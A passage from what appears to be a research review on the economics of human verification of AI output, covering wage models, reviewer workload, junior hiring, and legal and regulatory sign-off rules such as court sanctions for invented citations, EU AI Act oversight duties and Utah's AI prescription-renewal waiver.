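In this model, a person's wage depends on the work they can do that would take the most computing to replace. A clerk whose checks an AI can do for two cents each can avoid earning only two cents a check if they can also do work that is harder for AI. If a person has only one valuable skill and a new AI method suddenly makes it replaceable, their wage drops at once to the cost of the computing.

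Labour's share of total income falls towards zero even if nobody's wage falls. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing and the economy has 100 units of computing, workers receive half of all income. If computing grows to 9,900 units, workers still earn the same total amount, but it is now 1% of all income.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and earn their old income there. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy were also scarce, workers in the zone might be unable to afford them. The result applies to workers as a whole, so checkers could lose income while others gain.

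Catalini and colleagues object that Restrepo overlooks the need for verification. They argue that if nobody can tell whether AI did the right thing, more computing could produce a growing amount of work that only looks valuable. Restrepo's assumptions rule this out because they count a task as done only if AI has actually done it. The papers therefore differ on whether computing alone can ever make AI's work reliable.

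### When every output needs a person

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) presents a short model in which computing is plentiful but every output needs a human act, such as taking responsibility. Human time then limits output, so everyone has a job and all income goes to labour. Garicano thinks this describes radiology, where liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved and wages have reached record highs.

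However, expertise earns a smaller premium in this case. Suppose a free AI is right 98% of the time, an expert corrects half of its mistakes and a novice corrects none. The work is then right 99% of the time if the expert approves it and 98% of the time if the novice does. If all outputs are equally valuable, the expert's approval is worth only about 1% more. Everyone's time is valuable mainly because the work can't go ahead without a person.

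If AI can finish the work alone and there is more computing power than useful tasks to run on it, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. People who know more keep theirs and handle the problems the AI can't solve, but their number falls as AI improves.

Cheaper checking could help workers in general while reducing the pay for each check. Garicano points out that someone has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can do, by specifying it, supplying data and verifying the result. If this costs $120 and the AI's work is worth $100, nobody commissions the work. If better checking tools reduce the cost to $60, firms keep creating such tasks until computing becomes scarce again, and that scarcity gives human time a value. Many of the resulting jobs might not involve checking.

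### When it pays a checker not to check

These models mostly assume that people hired to check work will actually check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. The worker's and employer's interests differ because the employer usually loses more from a mistake, while the worker does the work of finding it. In the model, a worker who finds an error also has to redo the task.

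For example, suppose the importer's clerk would give up $5 to avoid the effort of a careful check, and loses $100 in bonuses for each error that escapes. If a careful check catches 60% of errors, and we ignore the work of correcting them, checking carefully is worthwhile for the clerk only when more than 8.3% of declarations contain an error. For the importer, it is worthwhile above 3.7%. Between those two rates, the importer wants careful checks that a rational clerk will skip.

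A better AI can therefore leave the importer worse off. When 10% of the AI's declarations are faulty, the clerk checks its work, and errors, false alarms and wages cost the importer $124.50 per declaration. If the error rate falls to 5%, the clerk stops checking. The importer then loses an average of $100 per declaration to errors and still pays the clerk $40, for a total of $140. With careful checks, the total would have been $84.75.

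| Situation | Escaped errors | False alarms | Clerk's pay | Total per declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faulty, clerk checks | $80 | $4.50 | $40 | $124.50 |
| 5% faulty, clerk checks | $40 | $4.75 | $40 | $84.75 |
| 5% faulty, clerk skips checks | $100 | $0 | $40 | $140 |
| 5% faulty, no clerk | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

Huang and colleagues find the same kind of sudden change in their general model. A worker does the task alone, uses AI and checks its output, or uses AI without checking, and a small difference in ability can move them from one option to another. Better AI can lead people who are bad at checking to rely on it too much. A small improvement in their own checking can do the same if it makes AI attractive before they can check it well enough.

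Huang and colleagues also apply the model to data from one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician labelled all 14 possible conditions correctly in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, while the AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between working alone and working with AI could easily be chance, and they offer the calculation only as an illustration.

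An employer who can tell when a check is careful can pay for that care directly. At a 5% error rate, a bonus of $3 for each careful check would be enough to get the clerk to check, and the importer would still be better off. But employers have trouble telling which checks are careful. In the study of programmers who missed silent defects, nearly all of them did extra checks, but many checked the wrong things. A bonus for opening files or running tests would have rewarded those checks too. An employer who can't tell whether checkers are doing the job will pay less for them.

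### How high the stakes have to be

The importer's clerk can also show what a cheap AI checker does to demand. Suppose the original AI makes errors in 10% of declarations and an AI checker finds and fixes 90% of them, so that 1% still contain an error. A human check still costs $40, catches 60% of the remaining errors and wrongly sends back 5% of sound declarations at $100 each. It is worthwhile only if an escaped error costs more than

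($40 + 0.99 × 0.05 × $100) / (0.01 × 0.60) ≈ $7,500

Before the AI checker was introduced, a human check was worthwhile for any error that cost more than about $740. That threshold is now ten times higher, although the clerk's skill and pay have not changed. If the clerk tends to miss the same errors as the AI, and so catches only 30% of those the AI leaves, the higher threshold doubles.

| Declarations still faulty when they reach the clerk | Smallest loss that justifies a check, if the clerk catches 60% | If the clerk catches 30% |
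|---|---|---|
| 10% | $740 | $1,480 |
| 2% | $3,740 | $7,480 |
| 1% | $7,490 | $14,980 |
| 0.2% | $37,490 | $74,980 |

The last row combines the importer's better AI, which makes errors in 2% of declarations, with the AI checker. Human checks might then make sense for a shipment of aircraft parts, but they would not for a box of shirts.

### How much output has to grow

Greater volume could make up for this. If the importer used to have a person check all 1,000 of its declarations and now has a person check 5% of 20,000, it still needs 1,000 human checks. At $40 per check, it still spends $40,000 on checking, but the average cost per declaration falls from $40 to $2.

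The 5% could be the declarations whose errors would cost more than $7,500, in which case the number of checks grows with the number of high-stakes shipments. If the importer only wants to know its overall error rate, the same few hundred random checks are enough at either volume, so it doesn't need more checkers as it grows.

Output grows 20-fold only if customers respond strongly to lower prices. If AI cuts the price of a service by 90%, each 1% fall in price has to increase the quantity sold by about 1.3% for sales to grow 20-fold. If each 1% fall increases the quantity by only 0.5%, sales roughly triple, and checking 5% of them takes about 16% as many human checks as before.

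Software might pass this test, since many firms would commission programs that are too expensive today. Customs declarations almost certainly wouldn't, because an importer files them to bring in goods, and cheaper paperwork won't make it import 20 times as many shirts.

### Where the models part ways

Each model's prediction depends on an assumption about checking that its mathematics can't test.

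| Assumption | Who makes it | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| An automated system's judgment is never better than a person's | Agrawal and colleagues (2025 model) | Better AI makes full automation more attractive |
| AI checkers share too many blind spots with AI producers to replace people | Catalini and colleagues | The price of a check falls with the price of computing |
| A fixed share of evaluation stays human | Gan | Human labour per unit of output can fall almost to zero |
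| Enough computing can replace any kind of human work | Restrepo | Checkers can stay scarce, and their pay can keep rising with output |
| Every output needs a human act | Garicano, in the case where all income goes to labour | Only people who know more than the AI keep their jobs |

Researchers can test some of these by measuring how often people and AI checkers miss the same errors, and whether that overlap grows as models improve. Gan's oversight residual is harder to measure because it depends partly on law. A legislature could raise it by requiring a human signature on every prescription, or lower it by waiving that requirement, as Utah did.

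The models by Catalini and colleagues, Gan, and Huang and colleagues all leave out the cost of rejecting sound work. This omission is serious when the AI is better than the checker, because people then often replace right answers with wrong ones. In the customs example, a false alarm costs only $100. If it cost $2,000, as much as an escaped error, then at a 2% error rate the average check would prevent $24 of loss and cause $98, so the importer would be better off without the clerk even if the clerk worked for free.

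## What has happened so far to checking at work and to the jobs where it is learned?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of AI's work people already accept unchanged, which none of these economic models does. The researchers had 41 language models do examples of over 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Experienced workers who knew the work from their own jobs rated each result from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it, giving more than 60,000 judgements in all. A score of 7 or more meant that the result was usable without edits.

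The raters found 60% of the results usable as they were. They considered 50% at least as good as an average worker's and 27% better. The share of usable results was lowest for legal tasks, at 50%, and fell only slightly as tasks got longer. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of usable results from leading models rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 88% to 97% of results to be usable by 2030, depending on task length.

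Someone still has to check which results are usable. If people review every result at the speed measured in OpenAI's *GDPval* study and redo the ones that fail, they spend 67% as much time as they would without AI when 60% of results pass, and 30% as much when 97% pass. The raters may also have been too generous, because they were guessing how a manager would react, which is different from searching for hidden errors.

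### How much time review takes back

When OpenAI announced *GDPval*, it described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. But *Counting the Bandages* notes that in the study itself, the job went only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as without AI once an expert had reviewed GPT-5's work and redone what failed.

The best-known trial with programmers found that AI slowed them down. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects in early 2025, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyses the data and gets 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks where AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

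A second trial, which began in August 2025, suggested the opposite. METR (2026) estimates that ten developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They probably understate the gain, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

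These times cover the whole task, so they don't show how much time went on review. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers about six kinds of work separately. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. On average, they reported spending less time on every kind of work except reviewing. Some became less cautious over the months, while others found that checking took more and more of their time.

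Review also finds things that tests miss. METR (2026) found that maintainers of open-source programs would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes it studied, all of which had passed the programs' automatic tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder. Unlike human contributors, the AI agents had no chance to respond to criticism, and the newest agent dated from late 2025. Maintainers may also reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, which is partly a decision about what they want.

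AI-written code doesn't seem to break more often than human code once it passes review. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-written code failed to build into a working program about 1.3 times as often as human code, but developers later withdrew it about 0.9 times as often. Withdrawals are a narrow measure because they mostly catch faults that somebody notices quickly. The AI-written code also used slightly more computing power over time.

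*Counting the Bandages* calculates how much less time a worker should spend on review as AI improves. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft. If 1% are faulty, the worker should spend less than a minute, and below 0.85% the worker should not check at all.

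Until then, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, however good the AI is. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking, so the finished work gets no more accurate. This assumes that every extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. Under other assumptions, the share of drafts that go out with an error changes as the AI improves, but the worker still checks less as errors become rarer.

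### More code for each reviewer

The clearest evidence of how people respond when AI gives them much more to check comes from software. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, estimates that those who adopted coding agents in early 2026 completed about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it goes in. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, a figure Kwa (2026) uses to estimate how much faster researchers now work.

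*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code review in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. The number of comments human reviewers wrote per line fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

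If output is 2.83 times as high and comments per line have fallen to between 36% and 46% of their earlier level, the total number of comments is between 1.0 and 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different groups, but it suggests that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

People still review most changes. They reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight points lower for AI-assisted changes, though the gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally. For accounts that submit 300 or more changes in a quarter, usually with automation, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by 2026, or about 40% in projects active throughout.

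Careful reviewers might still leave fewer comments, because AI tools may now remove small mistakes before a colleague sees the code, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

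Some code reviewers have changed how they check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time each took. Running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes (4.9 on average) than for human-written ones (6.0). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of the developers said they review agents' code by comparing it with the requirements, and 38% said they use automatic tests. Only 21% said they ask another developer, and 12% another AI tool.

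*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports more alarming figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. In its data on 22,000 developers, review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, and its review times may include time a change spends waiting for a reviewer.

### How faster drafts can lengthen the queue

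Waiting times can rise even when AI reduces the average human work per task. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show this for a team that handles tasks one at a time as they arrive. Without AI, a task takes an hour on average, and most take about that long. With AI, a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft. In 15% of cases, the reviewer misses an error that comes back later and takes another two hours and 20 minutes to fix, on average. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51, but the time varies much more from task to task, which can make waits longer.

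A long job holds up every task behind it, and more tasks pile up the longer it lasts. The average wait before work on a task begins therefore depends on the average of the squared times:

W = λ · E[T²] / (2(1 − λ · E[T]))

Here λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, T is the human time that a task needs, in hours, and E stands for an average. With Bartolucci and Vivo's figures, the formula gives these waits:

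| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 1.0 | Grows without limit | 5 hours 25 minutes |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 13 hours 45 minutes |

When a team has time to spare, AI makes customers wait longer for work to start, because occasional big repairs add more delay than the shorter average task saves. At half a task per hour, customers wait nine minutes longer, but the work takes nine minutes less on average, so they get their result at about the same time. For a busy team, AI shortens the wait considerably.

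Extra volume lengthens waits much more. If cheap drafting doubles the number of tasks from 0.5 to 1.0 per hour, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to nearly five and a half hours, even though each task needs less human work than before. A reviewer's time then becomes very valuable, because each hour of it also shortens the wait for everyone else in the queue.

An employer can respond by hiring reviewers, or the existing reviewers can check less. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate which drafts a sensible reviewer would check when time spent on one draft delays all the others. In one example, as risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, the reviewer goes from checking any draft with more than an 11% chance of an error to checking only those above 33%. More errors get through, even though the reviewer is still choosing sensibly. The fall in comments on GitHub is consistent with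 reviewers doing this, but it could have other causes.

### People still evaluate most deployed agents

In 2025, most companies that used AI agents relied on people to evaluate the agents' work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Evaluation relied mainly on people for 74% of the systems. In 68%, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One team's agent prepared requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and in many such systems an expert made the final decision.

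These figures count systems, so they don't show how many hours people spent checking or whether anyone was hired to do it. Pan and colleagues found their respondents mainly through their professional networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. The agents are also a year old.

The reason for using people matters more for the future than the percentage. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal test for their agent, partly because suitable tests are scarce and hard to make. Companies that later build such tests could do much of this evaluation without people. They would have good reason to, since 72% of respondents said they built their agents to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk.

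### Jobs that produce and jobs that evaluate

If AI were already shifting demand from producing to checking, jobs that consist mostly of producing should have started to do worse after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. To test this, Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET on a scale from evaluation to execution. On a random sample of 200 statements, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four people's scores, although any two people differed by about 24 points out of 100. Among white-collar jobs, accountants and proofreaders do a lot of evaluation, while mathematicians do more execution.

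Gan then compared the scores with employment in 323 white-collar occupations. Occupations with more execution grew more slowly, but they had been doing so for a decade before ChatGPT.

| Period | How much more slowly an occupation grew per year if its execution share was 10 points higher |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 |

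The data therefore don't show an effect of AI, but they don't rule one out. Gan's method could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.9 points a year on this scale, which is nearly as large as the pattern.

Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad groups of occupations. Health, education and management involve a lot of evaluation and have grown for reasons that have little to do with AI, while office support has declined. From 2019 to 2025, occupations with a 10-point higher execution share grew about 7% less. Within the same broad group, the difference was 1.4%, too small to distinguish from zero.

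Some of Gan's results fit an AI effect. Execution-heavy occupations with heavy use of Anthropic's Claude shrank by nearly 5% between 2022 and 2025, while the other white-collar groups grew by 3% to 7%. But the usage data come from conversations since December 2024, so we can't tell from them whether the heavy use or the decline in jobs came first. Gan also compared the same occupation across industries that had used AI to different extents before 2022. Execution-heavy jobs did worse in high-AI industries on one measure of AI use, but a similar, less certain difference existed before 2019. Those industries also used more software of every kind.

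Pay followed the opposite pattern to jobs. Between 2019 and 2025, average wages grew about 1% more in occupations with 10 points more execution. If employers were already competing for scarce checkers, we would expect wages to grow faster in evaluation-heavy occupations. There is no sign of such a premium here, though the averages could mislead because they also rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs.

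### A conference that ran short of reviewers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes both its submissions and the reviews that help decide which papers to accept. These records show how much work needed checking, which employment data don't. Gan used them to find that the number of papers reviewed grew from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while the number of reviews grew even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper got about three reviews in 2019 and has had about four since 2021.

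ICLR managed this partly by requiring, since 2025, that every paper have at least one author registered to review. Conferences rarely pay reviewers, so a 16-fold increase in checking created almost no paid work. A company can also add checking to the duties of its existing staff, as many software teams do.

Reviews may have become slightly less thorough. Their average length dropped from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it had been 404 in 2019. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, mostly by 2023. The field was growing quickly anyway, so we can't tell how much of the extra work AI caused.

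Gan also looked at whether checking suffered more for papers based on proofs, which somebody has to read, than for papers based on benchmark results, which a computer could in principle reproduce. The link between review scores and later citations weakened by about the same amount for both. ICLR's reviewers don't normally rerun experiments, so both kinds of paper depend on human reading, and a check that a computer could do saves no human time until somebody sets it up.

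### Where checkers come from

A person usually learns to check work by doing it first. A junior accountant who has spent months reconciling accounts knows which differences are harmless and which mean a payment has gone missing. If AI reconciles the accounts, the firm has them sooner, but nobody gets the practice. Gan's paper and several other recent ones suggest this could eventually leave too few people who can check work well.

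Any shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior checkers. Each year 3.3% of them leave, and 33 juniors who started ten years earlier take their places. If firms halve their hiring of juniors this year, the number of senior checkers stays at 1,000 for ten years, then falls towards 500, taking another 21 years to reach 750. Gan uses the same 3.3% rate in an illustration, and points out that data ending in 2025 can't test whether the decline will happen.

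A smaller supply of checkers would raise the pay of those who remain, as long as employers still needed them. But this shortage would take more than ten years to begin, and leading AI models have improved a great deal in two years, so AI may be able to do much of the checking by then. Training juniors matters most for work that AI still can't check, and firms have to decide how many juniors to hire before anyone knows which work that will be.

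Senior checkers may also be training AI to compete with them. When a partner in an accounting firm corrects a junior's work, the junior learns, but corrections to an AI's work can train the next version of the AI instead. This is the "codifier's curse" in Catalini and colleagues' model. Ratings like the 60,000 that Mertens and colleagues collected could also help train an AI that judges office work.

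### Are juniors losing out?

Two studies that Gan summarises suggest that employers have already cut back on junior staff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks rather than to help with them. Pay hardly changed.

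In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed about 65 million US workers through their online CVs. They counted a firm as adopting generative AI if it advertised jobs for people to introduce it. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment continued as before. The firms hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

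Remote work is another possible explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home. When they included both factors in one analysis of hiring, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. One possible reason is that employers are reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person.

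This is a serious problem for studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI, but less clearly one for Hosseini and Lichtinger, who compare firms by whether they adopted it. Still, firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in how much remote work they allow or how fast they expanded during the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger's result therefore makes an AI effect more likely but does not prove one.

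Gan's own test, which used a US government survey, found no sign that young workers in execution-heavy or AI-exposed jobs had become less likely to be employed. It could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points. However, it included only people who were already working or looking for work, and it didn't observe hiring. A graduate who fails to get a job at an accounting firm and works in a café instead counts as employed. The result is therefore weak evidence against a fall in junior hiring at firms that use AI.

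A profession that stops hiring beginners will later run short of people with enough practice to check work, whether the cause is AI or something else, such as remote work. If the cause is AI, though, the fall in hiring would probably get worse as AI improves.

### Learning to check with AI

Juniors who do get hired may learn less if AI does the difficult parts. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Bodkin and colleagues report that those who used AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, the skills that a reviewer of AI's code needs most. They also didn't finish significantly faster on average.

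The experiments covered people learning something new, so they provide little evidence on whether experienced programmers lose old skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to worry about that in 1983, when she argued that automation makes a system harder to supervise, partly because people lose abilities they no longer use. A programmer who has stopped writing code still has to recognise when an AI has written it badly.

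But people may be able to learn to check work without spending years producing it. In the experiment on silent defects, programmers fixed far more of them after seeing their results on only three tasks. An employer could have AI plant realistic errors in hundreds of pieces of work and show trainees what they had missed after each one, whereas in ordinary junior work a mistake might be discovered months later or never. The experiment was too short to show whether people trained like this would also catch errors that nobody had thought to plant.

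Such training would also cost employers more than junior jobs used to. Suppose a firm pays a junior $60,000 a year for work worth $50,000, so a year's training costs $10,000. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's work saves the firm only $5,000, and the training now costs $55,000. The firm may decide this is worthwhile if it expects to need the checker in ten years. But the junior can leave for a competitor as soon as the training ends, so each firm would prefer that another firm pay for it.

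## Would people still be paid to sign off if AI checked better?

Employers might keep paying people to sign off on work even when an AI checks it better, because the law may require a human signature, someone may have to answer for losses, or the people affected may want a person to decide. Sign-off is a named person's formal acceptance of responsibility for a piece of work, and it requires authority as well as accuracy. If an AI could predict every ruling a judge would make, its predictions still wouldn't be rulings, because the law gives the judge the power to rule.

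### What a lawyer's signature means

Courts have dealt with this many times, because lawyers keep filing AI-written briefs that cite nonexistent cases or quotations. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) concluded that the lawyer had done nothing to verify the brief and had then been evasive about using AI.

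The same court had earlier considered requiring anyone who used AI to certify that a human had checked the text, but decided against it because lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. In May, the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) took a similar approach. Anyone who signs a filing in Florida now vouches that they have read it and that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The state's lower courts can no longer require people to disclose that they used AI.

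Under these rules a person has to answer for the filing, and in Florida has to read it, but software can do the checking. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, also offers an automated reference checker. A program that searched the cited documents for each quotation would have exposed all 16 invented ones in the *Fletcher* brief. Some of the other misstatements are harder to catch, such as where the brief described an earlier decision as reversing a penalty when it had upheld one. A program would have to interpret the decision to detect that error.

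By October 2026 the database listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal technology company Vaquill AI (2026). The database includes only the cases that courts noticed, so it doesn't show how many lawyers file AI text unchecked.

A $2,500 fine gives lawyers only a weak reason to check. If a careful check takes three hours and the lawyer could otherwise earn $300 an hour, skipping it saves $900. The fine alone makes the check worthwhile only if the chance of being fined is above 36%.

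Lawyers can also lose their licences. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and had committed other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). If a suspension costs a lawyer $300,000 in income, a 0.3% risk of one is enough to justify the $900 check. An AI has no licence to lose, so its approval doesn't carry this kind of guarantee.

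### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. In the current text published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. *Article 26* requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

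These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

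For most systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it doesn't specify how many outputs they must examine. A few trained people might be able to oversee a system that ranks 100,000 job applications, if regulators considered that proportionate to the risk.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a list, is much stricter. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If an organisation wanted to act on 1,000 identifications a day and each confirmation took two minutes, the rule would create about 67 hours of work a day, however accurate the AI was. But the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses.

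### How Utah waived the physician's signature

Governments can also remove a requirement for human sign-off. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relaxes the state's prescription renewal rules for 12 months. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service, and leaves injured patients free to sue. The company must report monthly how often physicians agreed with the AI in the cases they reviewed.

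The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes such agreements as tests of whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". On this view, the law should require a physician's authorisation only until there is enough evidence that patients are safe without it.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that physicians also use renewals to reassess patients, and that without this reassessment people could stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years. If the board is right, counting unsafe renewals misses part of what physicians provide, because a drug can be safe to renew but no longer the best choice. But this is also a reason to have the AI suggest better treatments, so it justifies paying physicians only as long as they do that better than the AI.

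Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, that covers only 96 seconds. Once physicians review only one renewal in ten, as planned, the fees would cover up to 16 minutes per review, if the company had no other costs.

By October 2026, Utah had extended the experiment to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Nolla's AI writes new prescriptions for acne instead of renewing old ones. Its service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme (AP, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*,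 2026).

### Whoever bears the loss can choose the checker

Even where no law requires a signature, a firm may pay for checks to avoid liability for errors. Catalini and colleagues see this liability as the main source of demand for checking. In their model, spending on checks falls to the minimum as the firm's liability approaches zero.

Suppose the importer hands its customs declarations to a filing service whose AI makes errors in 10% of them. As before, a clerk's check costs $40, catches 60% of errors and causes $4.50 of needless rework. If the service has to pay the full $2,000 for each error that escapes, it gains about $75 per check. If its contract limits its liability to $200 per error, a $40 check saves it only $12, so it has no reason to employ the clerk, even though the errors and the harm are the same.

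But a firm that bears the loss can have machines do the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees with AI's work, and say that either a person or a firm could provide them. A press release about their research, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), describes companies "taking on both automation and risk underwriting". Firms and insurers are better suited to providing guarantees than individuals are, since an employee who earns $80,000 a year can't cover a $5 million loss.

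Catalini and colleagues still expect people to be involved, because a guarantor has to know how risky the work is and they think experienced people judge that best. But an insurer might not need to judge each piece of work. Suppose an AI checker leaves errors in 1% of declarations and each error costs $2,000. The expected loss is $20 per declaration, so an insurer could cover each one for $25. The insurer only needs a good estimate of the error rate, which it can get by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand declarations.

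The insurer could offer a discount to importers who also have a clerk check. A clerk who catches 60% of the remaining errors reduces the expected loss by $12, so the discount could be at most about $12, and no importer would pay a clerk $40 to get it. If each error cost $200,000, the same check would save the insurer $1,200 on average, so the insurer might insist on it. Insurance therefore leads to human checks in much the same cases as the importer's own calculations did, when errors are very expensive.

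Insurers also face the risk of one AI making the same mistake for all their customers. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a $2,000 loss in a year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely get more than 130. If there is instead a 1% chance that a faulty update affects all of them, the average number of claims is the same, but in a bad year the insurer owes $20 million. The insurer might pay experts to look for such faults before offering cover, at least until AI could do it. The amount of work for these experts would depend on how many AI systems there were to inspect, and hardly at all on how much those systems produced.

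The price of taking responsibility also falls as AI improves. Suppose each sign-off carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing a professional $300,000. The expected loss is $3 per sign-off, so a sensible professional would charge at least that much on top of payment for their time. If the AI becomes ten times less likely to make a serious mistake, that minimum falls to 30 cents.

Professionals could charge much more than that if the law required a licensed signature and few people held licences. The high price would then depend on the restriction, and companies like Doctronic would have a strong reason to ask for a waiver.

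### Signing without being able to judge

An employer who needs a signature more than a check may give the signer too little time to judge the work. Suppose a bank has one employee approve 600 AI loan decisions in an eight-hour day. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the employee can carefully check only 48 decisions. Even if careful checks catch 60% of errors, checking 48 loans at random would catch less than 5% of the faulty decisions. The signature would be very weak evidence that a decision is right, although the bank would know whom to blame if it is wrong.

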